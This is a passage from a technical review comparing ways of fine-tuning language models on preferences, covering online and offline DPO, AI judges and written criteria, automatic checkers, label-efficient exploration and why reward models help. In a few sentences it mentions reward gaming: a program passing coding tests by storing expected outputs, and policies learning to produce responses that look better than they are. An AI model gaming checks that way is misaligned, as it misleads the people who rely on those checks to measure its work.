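2. A judge model, prompted with instructions like those for human raters, picks the better one. It compares the pair in both orders and the program averages the results, because judges often favour a response for its position.
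3. The policy takes one training step on the new pair, using the loss from DPO or a similar method.

The policy now affects the loss both by generating the responses and by assigning them probabilities. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect of generating the responses when they compute the gradient, and treat each new pair as if it came from a stored dataset.

"Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback" trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model and used the large version to judge its responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% of the time and the reverse 8% of the time, with ties in the rest. In a four-way comparison, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, against 7% for offline DPO and 6% for RLHF. Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving. Online DPO also wrote longer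 responses, which raters tend to like, but it still led among responses of similar length.

These comparisons changed the labeller as well as the timing of the labels. Offline DPO learned from stored human labels, while online DPO learned from labels produced by a model much larger than the policy. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with smaller labelling models. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, a separate model used for evaluation, preferred online DPO to each alternative.

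| Judge used in training | Against supervised fine-tuning | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small (same size as the policy) | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| Small | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| Large | 95% | 82% | 87% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, so the large judge's quality explains much of the main result. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring online DPO with the smallest judge 3.41 on average and offline DPO 3.46. The outcome also depended on the task. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, a small policy trained with the extra-small judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

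A judge's instructions are easy to change. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26, still slightly above the 3.19 for supervised fine-tuning. With RLHF, the same change would have required new labels and a new reward model.

#### Scores in place of comparisons

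In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), trainers usually fit a reward model to a judge's comparisons. In direct RLAIF, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) use in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge scores each new response from 1 to 10. The program averages the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, so an even split between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. It then rescales this average and uses it as the reward.

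Lee and colleagues' summarisation test separates the effect of the judge from that of the reward model better than Guo and colleagues' comparisons do. The policy, judge and reward model were all the smallest version of PaLM 2. People preferred the policy trained on the judge's scores to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those in the reward model's training data.

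That reward model was trained on the judge's labels, though, so at best it could match the judge. The result shows that using a judge directly works better than training a second model to copy it, but not that a judge is better than a reward model fitted to human labels, which contain information about people that the judge may lack.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also uses a judge's scores. It argues that a choice between two responses is too narrow a form of feedback, and reports that training on scores worked better than online methods that use such choices.

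#### Whether the policy is only copying its judge

Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, attribute nearly all the benefit of AI feedback to the common practice of taking example responses for supervised fine-tuning from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then using a stronger one, such as GPT-4, as the judge. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's own responses did better than the existing methods with AI feedback. On this account, the policy mostly learned from the judge's labels what it could have learned by imitating the judge's responses.

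One of Lee and colleagues' results is hard to explain this way. On the helpfulness task, the judge was the same model as the initial policy, so it had no extra skill to pass on. People still preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time.

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but the best AI judges can still be too expensive to grade everything. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Opus's scores give the best possible training signal, but it may use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning on one plan, so collecting scores for every plan is impractical. Haiku therefore does the routine grading, guided by occasional written feedback from Opus.

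### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker can run code against unit tests or compare the last line of a solution with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the use of external checks in place of subjective preferences as an extension of RLHF, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Labelling every new response works best with checkers. A checker usually takes little compute to run and always gives the same response the same label. It isn't trained on earlier responses, so its test doesn't become outdated as the policy moves away from its starting point.

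Somebody must supply the tests or correct answers for a checking program, and no such program exists for tact or clarity. A checker may also test only part of what matters. If a coding task has three test inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass, and a solution can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. Trainers who want a label on every response still have to rely on a judge for most conversation.

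### A judge also generalises

A judge model uses what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, which may have included earlier preference labels, to predict how people would react to a new response. Averaging its scores over the policy's new responses is therefore a form of the direct method, and the resulting estimate has the judge's bias instead of a fitted reward model's.

Supporters of judges can reply that the bias should be smaller. A reward model may learn people's preferences from 50,000 comparisons of one policy's responses, while a judge has learned from far more text on far more subjects. The judge can also be larger than any reward model the trainer has the resources to fit, and it can follow written criteria. There is also no reason for its errors to be worst where the policy has moved away from a particular dataset. This reply depends on how well judges predict what people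 want.

#### Written criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that knowledge in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of responses. They chose pairs in which the worse response looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident, and pairs with complex instructions or flawed reasoning. Experts then wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The judges compared the responses in each pair without criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with the experts' criteria. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human preferences. Guessing would score 50%.

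| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

For all seven judges in the study, using the experts' criteria instead of their own improved agreement by 22 to 28 percentage points. The judges were much better at applying good criteria than at generating them. Five methods for generating criteria recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'.

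One prompt asked how much 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the response to ask for the rate, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%. Generating more criteria didn't help. When GPT-4o mini drew on 32 sets instead of 4, its agreement fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

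Better criteria would not remove every error. One judge, given the experts' list, noted that a response lacked the complete code the list required but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

The pairs are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often judges are wrong about ordinary responses. The models tested are also older than the best now available. But the difficult pairs matter for training, because a policy that learns from a judge will tend to produce responses that look better than they are.

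*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) almost closed the gap by learning criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The method then fits a weight for each criterion and a selector that picks six of them for any new prompt. With these criteria, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 82.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% using its own criteria and 83.1% using the experts'. A larger gap remained on safety prompts, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

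Sun and colleagues minimise the same logistic loss that trains an ordinary reward model, but apply it to a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts. So the improvement again came from fitting to past preferences. The test may also favour their method, because their training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. They removed examples with overlapping text, but the two sets could still reflect the habits of the same labellers.

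### Labels for one observation in 2,500

Even a cheap judge sometimes can't label everything. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, using programs that play the computer game NetHack. Their system, ONI, allows a direct test of whether fitting a model to fresh labels is better than using the labels alone.

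NetHack players explore a randomly generated dungeon, fight monsters and collect gold. Games can last tens of thousands of steps, and players may earn no points for working towards a useful goal until they reach it. The game prints short messages, such as one saying that the player has killed a goblin. Zheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, mark these messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. The program playing the game received an extra reward for each message marked helpful, and the reward shrank if the same message appeared again in that game.

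The system ran 480 games at once and collected about 30,000 steps a second. Over roughly 20 hours it played 2 billion steps, while the judge labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels:

- **A lookup table.** The program stores each labelled message. A helpful message earns a reward whenever it appears, and a message without a label earns nothing.
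- **A classifier.** A small neural network learns from the same kind of labels to predict whether any message is helpful, including messages the judge has never seen.
- **A ranking model.** The judge compares pairs of messages, and a reward model learns scores from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

They trained programs on four tasks. One was to increase the game's score, and the other three were to reach particular places deep in the dungeon. Without the extra reward, programs failed completely at those three, but all the versions of ONI made progress on them. The classifier did modestly but consistently better than the lookup table on all four tasks, and the ranking model brought no significant further gain.

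The table did well because the early part of the game repeats the same few useful messages, such as the one for discovering a hidden passage, and one label covers every later appearance of a message. The judge labelled only 0.04% of observations, but the table could give the correct reward for many more.

The difference grew when labels were scarcer. Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded labels, keeping first 10% and then 1%, which would leave about 8,000 labels. At 1%, the lookup table's performance collapsed, while the classifier did about as well as it had with all the labels.

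Which messages the judge saw also mattered. In one version of the ranking model, the system listed each distinct message once and drew pairs from that list, and the playing program failed to learn. It succeeded when the list kept duplicates. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the first version had too few labels on very common messages, including the blank one, which would be another instance of the coverage problem.

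#### How far the result carries over

Language models almost never write the same long response twice, so a lookup table would hardly ever find a match. Zheng and colleagues expect the classifier's lead to grow as messages become more varied, and by that reasoning a fitted model should help even more with text. The table's collapse is poor evidence about DPO, though, because nobody proposes to fine-tune a language model with a lookup table. DPO also gets no signal from unlabelled responses, but it compares pairs and changes the probabilities of similar text.

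The amount of computation differs too. Producing a step of NetHack takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to label it, which is why the judge labelled so few of the steps. In language model fine-tuning, writing a response also takes a lot of computation, and a judge can often grade every one, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The comparison between a table and a classifier arises only when labels are much scarcer than responses, which is normal with human raters but not with judges.

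Judging whether a one-line game message is good news is also much easier than judging a long answer. A small network could learn to do it from a few thousand labels from one consistent judge. Human preference labels are noisier and depend on subtler features. Finally, most of the tests combined the learned reward with the game's true reward, which limits the harm from wrong predictions. In language model fine-tuning, there is usually no true reward to combine with the learned one.

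### Making a limited number of labels go further

Using four graphics processors for labelling instead of one gave ONI many more labels but did not improve its play, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that many of the labels were redundant. Many preference labels are redundant too, so several researchers have worked on choosing which responses to label.

#### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

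Scheid and colleagues treat the choice as a problem in the design of experiments. They represent each response as a list of numerical features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. A comparison of two responses with features $a$ and $b$ then gives information only about the weights on $a - b$. After $T$ comparisons, the matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - b_t)(a_t - b_t)^\top$$

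measures how much the data show about the weights in each direction, where $\lambda I$ is a small constant term that keeps the calculation stable. If two responses are both excellent and nearly identical, $a - b$ is close to zero, the label is close to a coin toss, and $V$ barely changes. Comparing one of them with a very different response teaches more, even if that response is worse. The formula doesn't involve the labels, so a trainer can choose all the pairs in advance and send them to raters in one batch. Scheid and colleagues prove that their choice is close to the best possible in the worst case, but they give no experiments with language models.

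Han and colleagues apply the idea to DPO. Because generating text costs less than human labelling, they suggest generating many responses to each prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. Their criterion gives more weight to the directions that most affect the final policy. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the policy's shortfall from the best possible was 4% to 44% smaller than with one rival selection rule and 58% to 61% smaller than with another. Choosing responses by how often the reference model wrote them did badly in other simulations.

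The advantage also appeared with real language models. On film reviews, 175 selected comparisons gave a better balance between reward and KL divergence than 175 arbitrary ones. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, policies trained on a selected half of the 160,800 pairs beat policies trained on an arbitrary half when evaluated by GPT-4.1. These models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory holds only approximately for large models.

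#### Exploring during training

A trainer who collects labels during training can use earlier labels to decide what to ask next. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose comparisons to learn about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model, they prove that the total shortfall over $T$ comparisons grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the method guards against distribution shift. The average shortfall per comparison therefore shrinks at least about as fast as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. With $\beta = 1$, halving this bound on the average takes eight times as many labels.

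A policy can also stop producing a kind of response before anyone has found out whether it is good. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus for the kinds of response that past preference data leave most uncertain, and reports better results than strong alternatives with the same number of labels.

The largest measured reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters using fewer than 20,000 labels, and matched ordinary RLHF using 200,000. Earlier work on exploration had reported two- to fivefold reductions. The DeepMind team also predicts a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but that prediction is extrapolated from a fitted curve far beyond the data.

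The method fits a reward model, so it combines fresh labels with RLHF. It takes prompts in batches of 64, and the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small additional networks then makes 100 predictions of which response in each pair a person would choose. The method requests a label for the pair on which these predictions differ most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two ways of saying "positive".

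The program then updates the reward model on the 64 new labels and trains the policy on that batch and on another 64 prompts that get no labels. In each round the reward model scores 2,048 responses, of which only 128 belong to labelled pairs.

The signal used to update the policy for each response is the predicted chance that it beats the other response, minus one half. If one response has an 80% chance of winning, its signal is 0.3 and the other's is −0.3. Asghari and colleagues found that performance eventually collapsed with this rule, and that adding a small positive amount to every signal prevented the collapse.

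Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on fresh labels, without a reward model. The best version improved somewhat on ordinary RLHF but fell well short of online training with a reward model. The set-up may have favoured the reward model. To simulate human raters, they used a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This simulated rater chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and it also graded the finished policies. Real people's choices fit the formula less well, so a reward model might gain less from their labels.

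## Same labels, with and without a reward model

Many comparisons of training methods change several things at once. Guo and colleagues used different labellers for their online and offline policies, and Kreutzer and colleagues gave their reward estimator extra training data. To isolate the effect of a reward model, researchers have to train with and without one using the same labels and the same starting model, and in theory the reward model then gives no advantage.

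### The data-processing inequality

Write $W$ for what people want, $D$ for their labels and $\hat r$ for the reward model. Training produces $\hat r$ from $D$ without consulting people again, so a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies:

$$I(W; \hat r) \le I(W; D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Generating new responses doesn't help either, because the policy writes them and the reward model scores them without human input. The reward model's pretrained weights contain information about people, but a policy that starts from the same weights has that information too.

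Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model, which can only lose information from the labels, so often works better than using the labels directly. Part of the answer must be that the inequality limits how much information is present, but not how easy it is to use. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. A reward model could similarly turn the labels into a form that a policy learns from more easily.

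### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues showed that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough data to fit it perfectly. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods can agree even with few labels and poor coverage. Their proof has two steps. Both methods minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same labels, so if explicit and implicit rewards can express the same functions, both fits arrive at the same one:

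$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so exact reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ leads back to it.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The reward model can express exactly the rewards that some policy's probabilities imply, and no others.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss, and reinforcement learning then finds the exact best policy for the fitted reward.
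- The policy network can represent the policy that minimises DPO's loss.
- Both methods use the same labels, the same Bradley–Terry loss, the same reference model and the same KL coefficient.

The original proof also assumes that only one solution fits the labels best. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* drops this assumption and proves that the two methods have the same set of best solutions. The theorem doesn't determine which of these solutions each method will find, so the methods could still differ in practice. In the earlier example where people compared only responses A and B, policies with the same DPO loss gave the unlabelled response C very different probabilities.

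#### When the models can express different things

If the reward model and the policy differ in what they can express, the better method depends on which one falls short. The table assumes unlimited labels, exact optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
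| Yes | No | RLHF can do better |
| No | Yes | DPO can do better |
| No | No, with the same limits | Online DPO can beat both |

In the second row, RLHF optimises the true reward and finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO uses the network's limited capacity to match the labels. In the third row, the reward model's errors affect RLHF but not DPO. In the last row, online DPO can improve by fitting the rewards of responses the current policy writes, if those responses are labelled correctly.

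*Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern when a model learns from an expert's examples. Offline training matched the expert on reasoning tasks when the student model could represent the expert's policy. When the student can't represent that policy, offline training reaches a limit that online training can help overcome.

### An experiment with one loss and one set of labels

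Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two methods perform equally in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and about 92,900 of the Reddit summary comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained the policy with offline DPO and the reward model on the same pairs. The reward model started from the same supervised fine-tuned model as the policy, with one new output layer.

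For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair, and the policy trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings as before. Because the loss was the same throughout, PPO or another algorithm can't explain the difference. The policy wrote all its summaries before this training began, so the method was less online than ordinary RLHF.

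GPT-4o compared the generated summaries with summaries written by people for 600 posts. The table gives the win rates from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the labels | 52.2% | not reported |
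| Online DPO, starting from supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training from the supervised model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. When training continued from the smaller offline DPO policy, online training added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the human labels added only 2.5. Using the labels to train a reward model therefore produced gains that training the policy directly on them did not.

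With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. The lead over offline DPO is larger than that and appears at both model sizes, but the 1.4-point difference between the two online versions at 2.8 billion parameters could easily be due to chance.

The reference model also changes in the last row. Online DPO used whichever policy wrote the new summaries as its reference model, so a policy that started from offline DPO could move further from the supervised model. The comparison that starts from supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem.

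Swamy and colleagues also checked whether online training had improved the policies only in GPT-4o's judgment. They scored each policy on how well its probabilities fitted the human labels, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Online training improved this score too. The equivalence theorem assumes that offline DPO reaches the best solution, and this result suggests that it had not.

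The experiment used the same labels for both methods but not the same amount of computation. The method with a reward model generated 25 summaries for each of 92,900 posts, or about 2.3 million in total, while offline DPO generates none. The experiment also introduced the reward model and the new responses together, so the result alone can't establish which of them caused the improvement.

### Five explanations for the difference

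#### New responses may be more useful

Training a policy on its own current responses may correct it more effectively than training it on another model's responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after testing several alternative explanations. They also held the labels and the loss fixed, but used IPO instead of DPO. In the online version, a preference model trained on the stored labels compared the policy's new responses.

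At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally did better than offline training on all four datasets tested. Its best results were also higher, especially on summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Many settings were tried for offline training, while online training was hardly tuned, so the comparison if anything favoured offline training.

Tang and colleagues found that better coverage and better responses in the dataset couldn't convincingly explain the difference, and that larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training did improve when the stored responses were close to what the starting policy would write. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which response in a pair people preferred, but worse at writing good ones. This can happen because reducing DPO's loss isn't guaranteed to increase the expected reward, as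 *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes.

Swamy and colleagues object that the usefulness of new responses isn't a full explanation when a model fitted to the old responses provides all the new labels. Given a reward model, a program with unlimited computation could work out the best policy without sampling any responses. Their objection concerns the information in the new responses, which might still help a network learn within a limited number of steps.

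New responses also don't always help. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, used a ranking model called PairRM to label both stored responses and each policy's own. They measured progress by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Starting model | Before | After training on stored responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
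| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After one round of training on stored responses, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from a round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from a second round on stored ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy needs varied examples first and high-quality ones later. Their experiment doesn't test a reward model fitted to the same labels, because PairRM labelled every new response and the study counts PairRM's labels as correct. If anything, that should have favoured training on new responses, so Zephyr's first round is good evidence that new responses aren't always better than stored ones.

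#### Offline training may control drift poorly

DPO doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on responses outside the dataset, and *The Importance of Online Data* analyses the difference between the methods in terms of coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Earlier studies had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the gap completely. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, still does well on several benchmarks. Their own offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation but gave different results.

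#### Online training may be easier to optimise

Offline training might get stuck in poor solutions more often. Swamy and colleagues reply that both of their methods used the same loss and the same number of steps. A more refined explanation is that redundant examples can reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to finish even if the original squares already determined the answer.

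To test this, they also had the policy write summaries for the posts used in supervised fine-tuning, and had the reward model rank them. This second batch more than doubled the online training data but barely changed the win rate. The first batch might still have helped in the way the Sudoku example suggests.

#### A reward model may learn from more varied data

Online training still improved the offline DPO policy when Swamy and colleagues replaced the usual dataset with pairs written only by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. The benefit therefore doesn't require varied data. Developers often fit reward models to comparisons from many different models, and policies may not learn as well from such a mixture.

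In the same test, however, online training that started from the supervised model only roughly matched offline DPO. When the stored responses already came from the starting policy, training on a reward model's rankings of similar responses was no better than training on the labels directly. Some of the 6-point lead in the main experiment may therefore have come from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when its data resemble the starting policy's responses.

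#### A reward model may judge unfamiliar responses better

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, a 2024 paper by Tajwar and others, argues that online training has an advantage when the highest-scoring responses lie outside the labelled data. Swamy and colleagues point out that this assumes a reward model judges such responses better than the policy does.

They compared three kinds of score from networks of the same size: an explicit reward, the policy's log-probability alone, and DPO's implicit reward. The explicit reward predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The order was the same when they used each score to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. So the reward model judged new responses better, but its advantage on comparisons like those in its training data needs some further explanation.

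### Learning to judge may be simpler

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the rule for recognising a good response is often simpler than the rule for writing one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes needs to learn only that a route should reach the goal without going through a wall, while a model that produces routes has to know which way to turn at every position.

A language model faces a similar problem at each token. Suppose people prefer responses that end with a question, and the true reward is 2 for those and 0 for all others. A reward model has to learn only that one rule. The ideal policy must also choose its first word according to how likely that word is to lead to a question. If the reference model ends 90% of responses beginning with "Could" and 5% of those beginning with "The" with a question, and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy multiplies their probabilities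 by

$$0.1 + 0.9\,e^2 = 6.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 + 0.05\,e^2 = 1.32$$

before rescaling. Every other opening has its own multiplier, as does every later token. A pretrained policy already knows a lot about what tends to follow each word, so it doesn't have to learn all these numbers separately. But DPO has to adjust its token probabilities to reflect the rule, while a reward model only has to score the finished response.

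On this account, fitting a reward model first narrows the search for a policy. RLHF uses the labels to choose a simple reward and then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, so it never searches policies that are best only for a complicated reward. Offline DPO searches those policies too. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same result as RLHF if it could search only policies that are best for some simple reward, provided the policy network can represent them. There is no obvious way to impose that restriction without fitting a reward model first.

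One objection is that the reward model and the policy are networks of about the same size, so there are as many possible reward functions as policies. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to find simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The explanation therefore depends on how networks learn in practice, which the equivalence theorem does not cover.

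#### A case where RLHF needs fewer labels

A simple example shows how large the saving in labels could be. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of 10,000 features, but only five of the weights are nonzero. A method that looks for sparse solutions needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $5 \times \log(10{,}000)$, or about 46, while fitting all the weights without using sparsity needs a number roughly proportional to 10,000.

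Even when the reward depends on only a few features, a policy's token probabilities may depend on many, because each probability also depends on everything that might follow the token. One can construct a task of this kind in which RLHF needs significantly fewer labels than DPO to recover a good reward function. This proves that a reward model can reduce the number of labels needed without containing any extra information. It doesn't prove that human preferences depend on so few features, or that ordinary reward-model training would find the ones that matter.

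#### Tests of the explanation

Swamy and colleagues looked for signs that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Making the reward model much larger than the policy didn't help. These results fit the idea that the judging rule is simple, but noisy labels could also have limited all the reward models equally.

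*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then tests two tasks on which its explanation predicts no benefit from online training. The first was to summarise each post in two words. Writing so little takes hardly any planning, so it should be about as easy as judging the result. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and further online training raised this to only 23.2%. With summaries of normal length, the same step had added 9.6 points.

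The second task used a complicated reward. A program scored each summary by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden human-written summary appears in the same order in the summary being scored. A reward model would need to know the hidden text to judge accurately, and a policy that knew the text could write it out. Online training changed the average score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

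Both predictions were correct, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover them better. The policy's 25 attempts are also likely to include many duplicates, which leaves the reward model little to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the text that determined the score, so its rankings were probably too poor to help.

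The explanation also predicts that the benefit will disappear with enough labels, because the data would then determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a fairly steady lead of 10 to 12 points. They infer that the full dataset is far too small for the lead to disappear. They may be right, but then the test couldn't have counted against the explanation.

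The experiments show that a reward model can help, but the evidence for why is less clear. Other work has challenged the explanation that judging responses is easier than writing them, with evidence that implicit rewards do worse than separate reward models because they rely more on superficial features of the wording.

### Comparisons of PPO and DPO

Earlier studies mostly compared complete training methods. For example, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and others, 2024) compared offline DPO with PPO. Swamy and colleagues note that such a comparison changes both the optimisation method and the training data, so it can't show how much the reward model contributed.

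*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison and others, varied the data and the algorithm separately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that better preference data improved results by 8% in that study, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. It also estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by spending it on better preference data than on PPO.

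More recent comparisons include newer models but don't isolate the effect of the reward model. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PPO won 42% of the comparisons and DPO won 30%, with 28% ties.

The starting model can matter more than the method. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Qwen model trained with DPO directly from the original chat model won 46.9% of its comparisons with that chat model, excluding ties. With supervised fine-tuning before DPO, it won 82.0%. An alternative that the paper calls direct reward won 72.4% without the fine-tuning and 73.8% with it, so it scored higher than DPO only without the fine-tuning. For a Gemma model, direct reward scored higher in both cases.

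Model size can also change how the methods rank. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
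| 7 billion | 76.4% | 83.9% | not tested |

Online training went from slightly behind DPO to 8.9 points ahead as the model grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. DPO then went from behind supervised fine-tuning to well ahead of it at 7 billion. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 points of one another, regardless of training method. The tests measured correct answers to mathematics problems, which are quite different from people's preferences between summaries.

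Li also trained 20 variants of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. Changing the loss is therefore unlikely to be an easy substitute for training on new responses. Swamy and colleagues' main comparison found online training ahead at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but the reversals between model sizes make it risky to assume that this lead holds for much larger models.

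### An experiment that could decide the question

A better test would separate the reward model from the new responses. It would train four policies from the same starting model and the same human labels, with the same loss, reference model and number of steps:

| Source of the ranking | Stored responses | The policy's new responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | Ordinary offline DPO | The DPO policy ranks them by its own implicit reward |
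| Explicit reward model | The reward model relabels the stored pairs | The reward model ranks them |

If both policies trained on new responses did equally well, the benefit would come from the responses, not from the separate reward model. If the explicit reward model did better on the same new responses, the difference would measure its contribution. Relabelling the stored pairs with the reward model would show whether it helps even without new responses, perhaps by smoothing out noise in the labels.

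The closest evidence comes from Swamy and colleagues' best-of-n tests. Selecting among an offline DPO policy's summaries by its own implicit reward improved the win rate, so that reward can be useful for ranking the policy's new responses. Selecting with an explicit reward model improved the win rate more. But the researchers only selected among finished summaries and didn't train new policies on the rankings.

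People who had not supplied the training labels would have to judge the results. Each policy would need about 4,400 comparisons to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two win rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the test with larger models and more labels would show whether the reward model's advantage lasts.

Testing why a reward model helps would require a further experiment that makes the true reward more complicated while keeping response length, label coverage and the reward model's accuracy the same. If the advantage shrank only as judging responses became as hard as writing them, that would be strong evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

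## Why reward models and policies generalise differently

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can score any response, so researchers can compare it directly with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same labels. Swamy and colleagues found that the explicit reward model predicted people's choices between summaries more accurately. Other studies have tested whether it also does better on other kinds of text, and why.

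### Close on familiar data, behind on new data

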